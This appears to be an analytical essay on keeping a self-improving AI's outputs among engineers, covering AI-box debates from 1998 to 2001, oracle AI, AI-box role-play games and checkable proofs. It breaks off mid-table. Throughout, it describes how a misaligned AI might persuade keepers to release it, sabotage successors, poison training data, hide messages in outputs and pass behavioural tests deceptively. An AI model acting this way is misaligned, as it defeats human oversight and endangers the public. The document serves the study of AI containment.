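# Limiting a Self-Improving AI's Outputs to Its Engineers When Governments Want Access

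## What is being limited, and for whom

Companies that develop advanced AI now use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. A self-improving AI is one whose work helps build a more capable version of itself or its successor. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which each generation speeds up the development of the next. Some writers use the phrase more narrowly. *When AI builds itself*, an article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, which no present system can do.

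Suppose a company has a self-improving AI and suspects it may be dangerous. The system may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human interests (an older term for a powerful AI like this is "unfriendly AI"), or it may do exactly as people ask but be capable of things nobody should be able to ask for. The company doesn't want to delete the system but is afraid to sell it, so it lets only its own engineers see the outputs and plans to give more people access as tests allow. Then a government asks for access. The question is whether the restriction protected anyone in the first place, and whether it can last once a government wants to use the system.

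Anthropic and OpenAI are already close to this situation in December 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, Yeni Şafak's summary of an Axios investigation, says that both companies hold models stronger than the ones they sell and that many of their employees think those models are too powerful to release safely. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, an unreleased version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI also writes most of the developers' code. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company has announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But an Anthropic spokesperson told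 Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Four limits, and a program that escapes one of them

Outputs are everything an AI produces that people read, run, build or act on: answers, code, designs and advice. A rule that only engineers may see them limits who can read them, which is only one of four separate things a developer can limit.

A developer can limit what the system may output. Containment, called "boxing" in older texts, covers measures that keep an AI from affecting the world except through channels its operators allow. One proposal is the oracle AI, which would act on the world only by answering questions. Commercial products have a much weaker form of containment, through content filters and training to refuse harmful requests. Systems used inside the company tend to have fewer limits. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026)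 describes "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and in-house systems with permission to read proprietary code, write to experimental code and start training runs. A company that restricts outputs to its engineers may therefore also loosen the limits on what the system can output.

The company can limit who may read the outputs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends tiers of access within the company, based on need and possibly security clearance. Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), goes further and treats the engineers themselves as a risk to manage. Anthropic argues that once models can automate AI research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even a malicious insider with the fullest access could not get significant help from a model in causing a catastrophe.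 The controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone.

A developer can limit what people do with the outputs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of uses a developer might forbid: letting a model put code into production on its own, change its own weights, or access customer data without supervision.

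A developer can also limit who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's filters, logs or list of permitted readers, so one theft can undo all the other limits. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers would need defences that could stop thieves backed by leading states.

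Restricting who can read an AI's outputs does not restrict whom those outputs affect. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in an API, an interface through which programs call one another, by a factor of a thousand. Even if only the engineering team in charge could read what Claude produced, the fixes would still run on every server that carries the software and affect everyone whose requests pass through it.

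The engineers permitted to read the outputs may not read much of them, either. One engineer can hardly have read four years' worth of repairs closely in a month. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck as Claude's output grows, and it already has an automated Claude reviewer check each proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public site. Such a reviewer is useful against honest mistakes but less reassuring if the worry is the model's own intentions, since the author and reviewer come from the same family of models.

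Charnock and colleagues write that a misaligned or compromised model working on AI research could put exploitable flaws into code, poison its successors' training data, or manipulate the research meant to establish whether those successors are safe. Outputs used as training data may be the harder case, because they survive only as dispositions of the next model, which the company may sell, and not as a program that someone could later inspect. Companies already routinely use one generation of models to help build the next. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

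Limiting who can read the system's outputs is still useful. It keeps a stranger from asking the system for a weapon design and keeps the system from talking to millions of people at once. But code the system writes can affect any machine that runs it. To limit that, the developer has to decide where the code may run and who must check it first.

### What a government may want

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have written that governments increasingly see advanced AI as important to national security, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Stix and colleagues say companies may merge with government projects or come under partial state control. They also imagine a friendlier bargain, in which a developer tells the state about its internal systems in exchange for energy and better security. "Government access" can mean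 at least three things here, and they affect safety in different ways.

Access to use is permission to put a model to work for one's own purposes. When a ministry or an army gets it, more people read the model's outputs, and those outputs run in more places, many of them where the developer can't see them. If the model is misaligned, this is the most dangerous thing a government can ask for. In its policy, Anthropic places the near-term risk of sabotage by AI mainly inside AI companies, where models could tamper with their successors and with the evidence about their safety, and expects that the risk may later extend to systems deployed within government. If the model is obedient, the danger is in what officials order it to do.

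Access to inspect is permission to test a model or examine its records in order to judge its risks. The case for giving governments this kind of access is much stronger. Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders cannot reliably find out which systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. Internal models also generate none of the user reports, press coverage and independent research that products on the market do. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data. Charnock and colleagues describe AI inspections in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found ways around the filters, including some that worked almost universally, and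 the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

Inspection carries a risk, though, which depends on what inspectors take off the company's site. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request a model's code, data and weights. An agency with a copy of the weights can run the model as well as judge it. OpenAI's arrangement with four private assessors suggests a way to avoid this. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, published by ITPro, reports that the assessors may see saved copies of models in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure environment on the company's own site. Nothing in the arrangement would stop government inspectors from working the same way.

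A government may also want to decide who else may use the model, which it can do without running or examining the system. The effect on safety depends on the grounds for the decision. A state reduces the risk if it keeps a dangerous model from careless users, but adds to it if it gives the model to favoured firms or its own allies before anyone has finished testing it. Either way, the developer no longer controls how fast access expands. Little settled practice exists for such decisions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that company frameworks and regulations specify what developers must do as capability rises but include little on who may obtain that capability. It proposes assigning users to tiers with the same tests and thresholds that developers already use on their models.

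### From in-house use to the public

Those thresholds belong to a sequence of stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. At external deployment, the concerns also include misuse and misalignment at scale. Before a general release, a developer may add a restricted one, giving the model only to approved organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. With either kind of release, the developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let users send requests, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as hosted access.

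Stix and colleagues, and later Kwon and Casper, limit the term "internal deployment" to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside the company and are also sold to customers. A wider definition is better for a self-improving AI, because a model can keep helping to build its successor after customers get access to it. Under that definition, internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for AI research, whether or not the company ever releases it.

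Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used in-house before their public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), but other models may never be released. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One interviewee described a middle course called distillation, in which the company withholds a large model but sells cheaper models trained on its outputs. The public would then use the large model's outputs only indirectly, through the cheaper models.

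Capability-gated deployment means deciding who may use an AI, and for what, based on what tests show it can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The safeguards for a High rating depend on the subject. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, a High rating in biology and chemistry calls for security controls and, if the model is released externally, protection against misuse. In cybersecurity, it probably also calls for protection against misalignment when the model is used internally at large scale. For self-improvement, it calls only for security controls.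 If that reading is right, this version of the framework requires OpenAI to protect a High-rated self-improving model from theft but does not specify which engineers may use it, or for what.

A high risk rating does not keep a model off the market. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had already begun to rewrite its safety rules by then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

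A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress runs at double the fastest sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, counting both bigger computers and better algorithms, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

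The consequences of crossing the line are less exactly defined than they used to be. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were racing ahead. The chief executive and a designated officer now decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

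The tests do least to constrain the step from research to in-house use, where a self-improving AI does its most important work. Anthropic has committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already deployed inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Even with the 14-day wait, the model could help build its successor before anyone outside the company learns that it exists.

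## The sealed laboratory: mailing-list arguments from 1998 to 2001

People argued about a company like this one long before any company could build such a system. In December 1998 Brian Atkins asked the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to remake human life, whether its members had ever discussed how to contain an AI securely. Many members seemed sure that an AI would escape whatever its keepers did, which Atkins found far-fetched.

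After the first few replies, Atkins (1998) made his question more specific in a post to the thread *Singularity: AI Morality*. He imagined a large corporation that builds a "slave" superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to bring down its business rivals. The corporation keeps the machine in a physically secure room with no Internet connection and imposes very strict procedures on the people who deal with it. He asked whether this shouldn't be enough to contain the AI, leaving aside silly television plots and wild discoveries in physics.

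Three people had already answered his general question. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), then 19 and later one of the best-known writers on AI risk, gave four reasons for doubt. Software has flaws, and even Java, which he described as a language designed for nothing but security, had turned out to have one. Human minds have weaknesses too, and a superintelligence that understood them would need only one person to create an opening. Good software might not help against an AI that exploited the physics of its own computer. Finally, Yudkowsky guessed that enough layers of protection would slow the AI by a factor of a thousand, so that less scrupulous groups would have one ten years earlier. (A thousandfold is about ten doublings, so he was assuming that computers double in speed every year.) This last objection would apply even if the AI could not escape.

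Dan Fabulich (1998) thought the AI would work out that it was in a box and that people had the power to let it out. It would eventually convince the few people it needed, so it wouldn't have to break through anything.

Billy Brown (1998) listed six problems with sealing a superintelligence in a laboratory. Nobody had achieved perfect security even for programs that humans write. A superintelligence would need faster machines and more complicated programs, which would make security harder, and it would be a better programmer than the people guarding it. Its keepers would have to talk to it to find out what it was like, and it could then persuade them, bribe them, or give them valuable programs with seeds of itself inside. It might argue in court that it was a person held as a slave. Reporters might take up its cause. Brown noted that he was only human and had thought of all these problems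 in 15 minutes.

Atkins's facility answers some of these objections. A software flaw has much smaller consequences if the computer has no network connection, and strict procedures can keep reporters and lawyers out of the room. Atkins excluded exotic physics by assumption. But the facility still has staff who talk to the machine, and Fabulich's argument depends only on that. Cutting the machine off from other computers also makes Yudkowsky's problem with cost worse.

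A little over an hour later, Brown objected to the company scenario itself, asking what the company would use the AI for. It could write programs that no human understood, to run on computers outside the vault. It could design machines that no one understood, for people to build. Or it could give people advice on their political and economic problems, which they would act on. In each case the output has to leave the vault to be useful, so Atkins's corporation couldn't beat its rivals if it kept the AI's work inside.

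Brown thought that a "merely Transhuman" AI, somewhat more capable than people, might produce something useful. He expected any output from a superintelligence to be a trap that could free it, destroy humanity, or both. That conclusion assumes that the AI is hostile and that people can't check what it gives them. How well they can check depends on the output. If the AI finds the factors of a very large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. If it writes a million lines of code that nobody understands, people learn what the code does mostly by running it. A company would be much safer if it released only results that people can check, but it would give up most of what Atkins's corporation wanted.

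The company would also have to know whether its AI was still on the safe side of Brown's line. In the same thread, Robin Hanson (1998) defended preparing for this by creating many AIs, watching how they treat one another in contained environments, repeatedly selecting those that behave morally, and releasing them once their behaviour seems stable. Yudkowsky objected that any AI you could safely contain was not the kind to worry about. Hanson replied that great powers grow out of smaller ones, so people could try to make the small ones moral and hope that their descendants inherited some of that morality. This is an early form of capability-gated deployment. Its weakest step is the hope that morality will be inherited, since good behaviour in a weak system is only indirect evidence about the stronger system that follows.

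### A state project, August 1999

Jeff Davis's *IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)* (1999) described a sealed laboratory that belonged to a government. Davis expected the military potential of AI and of human intelligence amplification (IA) to guarantee that governments would monitor anyone working on either. Fear that an adversary might develop them first would push the United States to stay ahead. Once machine intelligence looked attainable, an American programme would begin in earnest, with layers of containment to keep intruders out and the AI in. The project would have off switches and controlled access, and would withhold or severely restrict new capabilities until it had verified that it could control the system.

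Davis thought this cautious approach made runaway self-improvement unlikely, but he disliked its consequences. The AI would eventually realise that it was in a cage and that its keepers feared it. Letting it reprogram itself seemed incompatible with controlling it. He wrote that even government at its best would be a poor master for a superior intelligence, and that the military and intelligence services fell well short of that standard. J. R. Molloy (1999) had fewer doubts. He argued that nobody would build such a machine outside a completely secure environment because nobody had a practical reason to. He overlooked the reason Anthropic and OpenAI sell capable models to the public, which is that people pay for them.

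Yudkowsky rejected the plan the same day. He argued that self-improvement runs away for technical reasons that careful management doesn't change. He thought containing a superintelligence was useless, and that a slow, staged development would last only as long as the keepers could convince the AI to stay slow. He called verified control "technically impossible". Writing in the summer before the year 2000, he asked how people who couldn't get a program to understand what year it was could expect complete control of an AI. He said he would gladly join a government project, but not one that wanted to load the AI with coercive controls.

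Four days later Davis answered that a program can't outgrow the computer it runs on. If the keepers give the first AI only the minimum hardware it needs, its improved descendants have to run on the same hardware. Better code may bring a substantial jump in ability, but a limited one. The project could therefore experiment to learn how the size of the jump depends on the starting program and the machine, and add hardware in steps.

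Yudkowsky replied that the first self-improving AI would probably be so inefficient that its hardware could support transhuman intelligence once it had better code. He was less sure that the hardware could support superintelligence. He also doubted that anyone would run Davis's experiments, because the last AIs that humans wrote would be too expensive to build several times.

Davis and Yudkowsky can both be right about the limit. Suppose that what an AI can do depends on the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently its code uses it. With the hardware fixed, self-improvement stops when the code can't get any more efficient, as Davis said. But if the first version is only 1% as efficient as the best possible code, it can still improve a hundredfold on the same machine. Safety depends on whether the limit lies below the level at which the AI becomes dangerous, and neither of them had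 a way to measure that. A developer would have to find out from early versions, without adding hardware in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI have built and tested one generation of models after another, which is closer to what Davis expected than to what Yudkowsky expected. But they have also kept buying bigger computers, which raises the limit Davis relied on.

Davis's test of control has a more serious problem. He wrote that if the AI says what you want to hear, you proceed, and if not, you change the code until it does. Then you give it more hardware and watch for signs of "attitude". This procedure selects for an AI that says the right things. An AI with good motives would pass, and so would one that had worked out what the examiners wanted. Yudkowsky thought a transhuman AI would understand people well enough to find the inputs that made them behave as it wished. His argument requires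 a very capable AI, but even a modest system can learn to pass Davis's test by giving the answer that gets it approved.

John Clark (1999) doubted that a secret state project would win. He estimated that deep secrecy slows a project's progress by about 30%, and he thought the brightest researchers would go to companies, where they could make astronomical amounts of money. He was right about the companies, which now build the leading models. He also asked whether a researcher would deliberately slow down after spending a whole career on the problem, while making good progress and not knowing whether a rival was ahead. Clark admitted that people who were no geniuses had talked him into stupid things, so he expected that a very intelligent AI could talk him into turning off the safety switches.

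Yudkowsky proposed avoiding the state altogether with an open-source project whose programmers would use encryption to stay anonymous. Davis said he would like to see it happen but doubted that the authorities would allow it. He argued that they wouldn't let private citizens build a nuclear bomb or a lethal virus, except under contract and the strictest oversight, and he didn't think they would let Yudkowsky and his friends build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky then proposed a design in which every participant would hold a copy and the AI would keep working even if FBI agents joined and sabotaged some of its parts.

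Such a project might survive a government's attempt to stop it, but it would give up control over who could run the AI. Robert Bradbury (1999), who also favoured open source as a way around the military, recognised that if a few million people ran the AI on their home computers, it would take only one of them to remove the safety interlocks.

So far governments have mostly not treated AI the way Davis expected. Companies openly build and sell advanced models. But he did see that when a state takes an interest, a private developer has to choose between working under contract on the state's terms and trying to stay out of its reach.

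### Feynman's visitors, June 2001

While these writers all worried about what the AI might do to its keepers, Fabulich (2000) began to consider the public. He was replying to James Rogers, who wanted hard limits on an AI's computing resources until safeguards were ready and thought that an AI held below its potential would still be extraordinarily useful. Fabulich found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up permanently while it begged for a little monitored access, even just a web browser. He wrote that the keepers could cut off all communication, but this would turn the AI into "a giant space heater" that they might as well switch off.

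In June 2001, Carl Feynman took the argument a step further on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, by considering an AI that never begs to be let out. Another member, Jimmy Wales, had proposed visiting a boxed superintelligence for 30 minutes with a gun and no key. In this scenario, the AI's designer had done his best to make it friendly, but nobody knew whether it was. Feynman agreed that you can easily keep an AI in a box if you never mean to let it out. But he said an effective jail also needs a way to release the prisoner, and he asked when the keepers would use it.

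Feynman imagined five people visiting the sealed AI. The first comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, the second with advice that saves her marriage, and the third with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The fourth has spiritual insights that start a mass movement, and the fifth has the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI is very nice throughout and never asks to leave. Later, the billionaire returns and offers five billion dollars to let the AI run a mutual fund, the mathematician asks to correspond with it, and the movement's followers hold a vigil on the lawn. Feynman asked whether, even if the keepers still refuse, the board of directors will too, or the system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape, or the crowd outside, or the government.

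The argument behind the story has five premises:

1. The keepers let people question the AI and take its answers away.
2. Some of the answers are very valuable, and outsiders learn where they came from.
3. People who have had such answers, or who want them, press for more access than the box allows.
4. A friendly AI and a patient hostile one behave the same way in the box, so good behaviour doesn't tell the keepers whether release is safe.
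5. Someone who is able to release the AI eventually gives in to the pressure, or was part of it all along.

Therefore the AI gets out whether or not it is safe, and it doesn't have to manipulate anyone to do so.

The keepers could refuse to ask the AI anything, but then it would be no more useful than Fabulich's space heater. A company that has paid for the system will want to use it. Allowing only its engineers to do so keeps visitors out, but the engineers still leave with the AI's answers, and the company still uses those answers in what it sells.

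Keeping the outputs among engineers does more to weaken the second premise. Someone who buys a new drug may never learn that an AI designed it, and people can't demand access to a system they haven't heard of. But the company has reasons to tell them, because it needs investors and recruits, and an AI that cures schizophrenia would attract both. Its employees also talk, which is how Axios came to report on the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. Even without public enthusiasm, government officials may want the system after one briefing about what it can do.

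What people would press for is less clear than the story suggests. Most of Feynman's visitors don't ask the keepers to set the AI free. The woman wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, the mathematician wants more letters, and the spiritual leader wants counselling for his followers. These requests would only give the AI more people to talk to. Only the mutual fund and the pharmacologist's request for a brain scanner, a laboratory and patients would let it act on the world in new ways. The keepers could therefore agree to many of the requests and still say that the AI was in its box. This makes a sudden release less likely than Feynman implied and a gradual one more likely. Each new group of users looks like a small addition, so the AI may get out without anyone ever deciding to release it.

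The fourth premise is persuasive as long as the keepers can judge the AI only by its conduct, because an AI that wants to get out has every reason to be helpful until it does. But Feynman gave no argument that conduct is the only evidence people could ever have. If researchers learned to examine a system's goals directly, the keepers could tell a friendly AI from one that was waiting to escape, and would know when to open the box. Until then, the same difficulty applies to Feynman's own remedy, which was to build the AI to be friendly instead of building it "any old how" and jailing it. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), dated the same day as Feynman's message, describes a design meant to produce such a mind. But in Wales's scenario the designer had already tried to build a friendly AI, and it was in the box because nobody could tell whether the attempt had worked.

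Whether someone eventually gives in depends on who is asking. Institutions can refuse even desperate people with good reasons, as drug regulators do when they withhold promising medicines from dying patients until trials are finished. Regulators can do this because the law supports them and they don't profit from saying yes. A company has neither advantage, since its board answers to shareholders who would like the five billion dollars, and a government that wants the AI can change the law or offer a contract. Feynman put the government at the end of his list and didn't say how it would get its way. Only the government can compel the company to agree, so the premise that someone eventually gives in is most plausible when a state wants access to use the AI.

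### How the risk grows with the number of readers

Fabulich and Clark thought the danger lay in the people who talk to the AI, so the number of those people matters. The AI's real chance of winning over a reader is unknown, but if it were 0.5% for each reader, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* readers hold out would be 0.995ⁿ. The probability that at least one is won over would then be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 4.9% for 10 readers, 22% for 50 and 63% for 200. It first exceeds 50% at 139 readers.

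Bradbury's open-source project would be too risky even if each participant were very unlikely to remove the interlocks. If each of three million participants had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would.

A company can lower these probabilities by requiring two people to agree before anything leaves the room. With 10 readers, the probability that the AI persuades at least two is 0.11%. With 200 readers, it is still 26% if any two of them can act together.

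But readers may not fail independently. They have similar training and the same employer, so an argument that works on one may work on others. Some may let the AI out without hearing any argument. In December 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he would let a boxed AI out immediately because he was its friend, and that he thought the same would be true of anyone self-aware enough to resist it. A company that hires people who share that sympathy has many readers with the same weakness.

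Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has an argument that persuades one reader in twenty, and a 90% chance that it has no argument that persuades anyone. Each reader's overall chance of being persuaded is still 0.5%.

| Readers | Independent: at least one won over | Independent: at least two | Shared weakness: at least one | Shared weakness: at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.11% | 4.0% | 0.86% |
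| 50 | 22% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| 200 | 63% | 26% | 10% | 10% |

A shared weakness makes it less likely that any reader will fail, but it also makes the two-person rule much less useful. With 10 readers, the chance of the AI winning over two is about eight times what it would be if they failed independently. With 200, the rule makes almost no difference, because an AI with an argument that works will almost certainly win over two of them. A company would do better to choose a second approver who works for someone else and doesn't talk to the AI.

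The risk also grows with time. If the 0.5% is each reader's yearly risk, 10 readers over ten years have a 39% chance of at least one failure, the same as 100 readers in one year.

The calculation also leaves out what happens to an output after someone has read it. If Atkins's corporation appointed a single reader whom no argument would persuade, the formula would give a risk of zero, even if that reader approved programs for customers' computers without understanding them.

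## Oracle AI: a machine that only answers questions

Brown thought that a sealed AI's work had to leave the vault to be useful, and that anything a superintelligence sent out might be a trap. An oracle AI, which only answers questions, is an attempt to let out as little as possible. *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), examined the proposal in detail.

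An oracle AI looks safer than an AI that acts. An AI that runs factories or armies needs goals that fit human interests in every situation it meets. An oracle has to give accurate answers and stay confined, which seem like simpler problems. Its keepers can also cut its connections, choose what it learns about the world, and decline to act on its answers.

They still found most of the control methods discouraging. They thought developers should always use physical containment, but that it wouldn't be enough. Shaping the oracle's goals looked more promising, though nobody understood AI motivation well enough to rely on that method. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

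Some dangers would remain even if the hardware were perfect. The person who questions the oracle is part of the security system, and an AI that understands people could manipulate them through its answers. The owners may also use the oracle selfishly, since even an honest oracle could tell them how to corner a market or win a war, and the box wouldn't protect anyone else from the owners. Some answers are dangerous even when the question is innocent. A researcher who asks how to make a virus less contagious may learn something about how to make it more contagious.

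If only a few engineers see the oracle's answers, a dangerous answer is less likely to leak. But the owners can more easily use the oracle selfishly, because fewer people know what they are asking. The same is true of a government with sole access, which can also use its army to act on the answers.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky had already tried to show that an AI could talk its way past a gatekeeper. His *AI-Box Experiments* (2002) announced the first two rounds of a role-playing game held over private text chat. One person plays a boxed AI, and the other plays a gatekeeper who is sure that nothing could persuade him to open the box. If the gatekeeper hasn't opened it when the game ends, the AI player pays him a small sum.

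Before those two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules and said he had followed the AI player's rules in both games. The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper money or anything else outside the game, and can't win by tricking him into typing the words of release. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. He decides without a committee or advice from friends. If he runs a test on the imaginary AI, the AI player makes up the result.

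Yudkowsky beat Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. He later played three more games against people who offered thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, which left him with three wins in five games. The five players weren't a random sample, since Yudkowsky chose his opponents and decided when to quit. Even if they had been, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

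The players never published the transcripts because Yudkowsky didn't want sceptics to read one and insist that they would have held out. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from judging whether a trained engineer guarding a real machine would give in too. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose and could have colleagues to consult, but would also have to hold out for years against something that might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky. The transcripts might have shown which of these differences matters most.

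The games are evidence against the claim that no one could ever be talked into releasing an AI through a text channel, because a single honest counterexample is enough to refute it. But they can't show how many of a company's engineers would give in.

They also leave out the problem that Brown raised. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device hasn't released the AI, even if a real AI could obviously use the device to escape. A gatekeeper could therefore win the game by refusing every plea for release while accepting dangerous designs. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a third party would judge whether the gatekeeper had accepted such a design, but left it to others to try.

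### When advice becomes control

An oracle could gain control even if nobody released it from confinement. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for controlling AI at or above the human level, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argue that people may lack the time, ability or confidence to check an oracle's advice. They cite an earlier warning about APACHE, a computer system that advised doctors. As doctors came to trust it, following its recommendations could become routine and questioning them difficult, until the system was in effect making the clinical decisions.

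Sotala and Yampolskiy also point to officials who follow procedures strictly so that nobody can blame them for a mistake. Following an oracle's advice would protect them even better. A minister who fails can say that anyone would have followed the advice, unless they rejected it and have to explain why.

Deferring to the oracle can also be reasonable. Suppose that an oracle answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly, that a human expert answers 90% correctly, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 10.8% of questions. The oracle is right and the expert wrong on 9.9%, so the oracle is right in 11 out of 12 disagreements. An expert who knows this and can't investigate further should defer every time, which leaves the human formally in charge but no longer changing any decision.

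This calculation assumes that the oracle is honest. A misaligned oracle can answer ordinary questions well for years and then mislead people once, on a question that matters, and its record would make the false answer more convincing. The calculation also assumes that people eventually found out which answers were right. For many important questions, such as whether a proposed successor will be safe, they may not find out until it is too late.

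### Answers that people can check

If people could check each answer themselves, they wouldn't need to trust the oracle's record. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) tried to work out how much one could get from a hostile AI far more intelligent than its owners. He pictured it as a genie in a bottle that speaks through a filter. The owner can either destroy the genie or free it into a world from which it can't affect ours, and the genie wants above all to avoid destruction.

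Christiano restricted the genie to problems whose solutions a program can check, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. His first filter blocks everything except a correct solution. He rejected it because a correct proof could still contain a message that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence.

His second version checks the proof but keeps it hidden, and tells the owner only whether the genie found one. The filter always replies after exactly ten minutes, so the genie can't send a signal through its timing. The owner then asks new genies narrower questions, such as whether they can find a proof of a certain length or one that begins with a certain digit. The replies gradually determine a proof that no genie was free to choose. Christiano estimated that a more efficient method could extract a proof a trillion symbols long with about 80 questions. Finding the shortest length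 by repeated halving takes about 40 questions, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion, and adding random conditions until only one proof satisfies them all takes about 40 more.

The plan depends on each genie giving a proof whenever it can. Readers objected that genies in separate bottles might predict one another's behaviour and coordinate without communicating. Some could withhold their proofs and accept being destroyed, so that the search would end on an answer the group had chosen. Christiano accepted the criticism and added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". He had already written that he didn't think boxing an AI was a good idea.

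Even if the genies conspire, they can't get a false proof past a sound checker, so the objection doesn't affect that part of his proposal. But the owner no longer has any assurance about why the AI chose this correct proof over all the others.

Christiano's example came true in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with an unreleased version of Claude, published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It was far too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks proofs by applying basic logical rules to every step. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

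Besides checking that each step was valid, the checkers had to confirm that the theorem was really the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions, which they did, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked an inert export of the proof to avoid any malicious code in the original files. The process took a day. People outside Anthropic could therefore establish that an internal model's answer was correct without access to the model and without trusting it or the company.

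But the mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human fully understands the proof yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians will now study it for ideas, which brings back Christiano's worry about what else a correct proof might contain. If one line in a hundred could take either of two equally valid forms, the author would have 170,000 free choices, enough to encode about 21,000 characters of text, though this is no reason to think that Claude did so.

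A proof checker also cannot judge how the AI found the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a scenario Bostrom published in 2014, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. The resulting proof could still be correct and pass the check.

### A smaller answer or a checkable one

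A company that wants a faster circuit for multiplying numbers on the chips that train its AI could ask an oracle for very different kinds of help.

| Output | Usefulness | How people can check it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer: can a circuit half the size do the same job? | Low: engineers learn whether to keep looking | They can't check the bare word; a filter could confirm a "yes" by testing a hidden circuit | Low: engineers waste time or give up too early |
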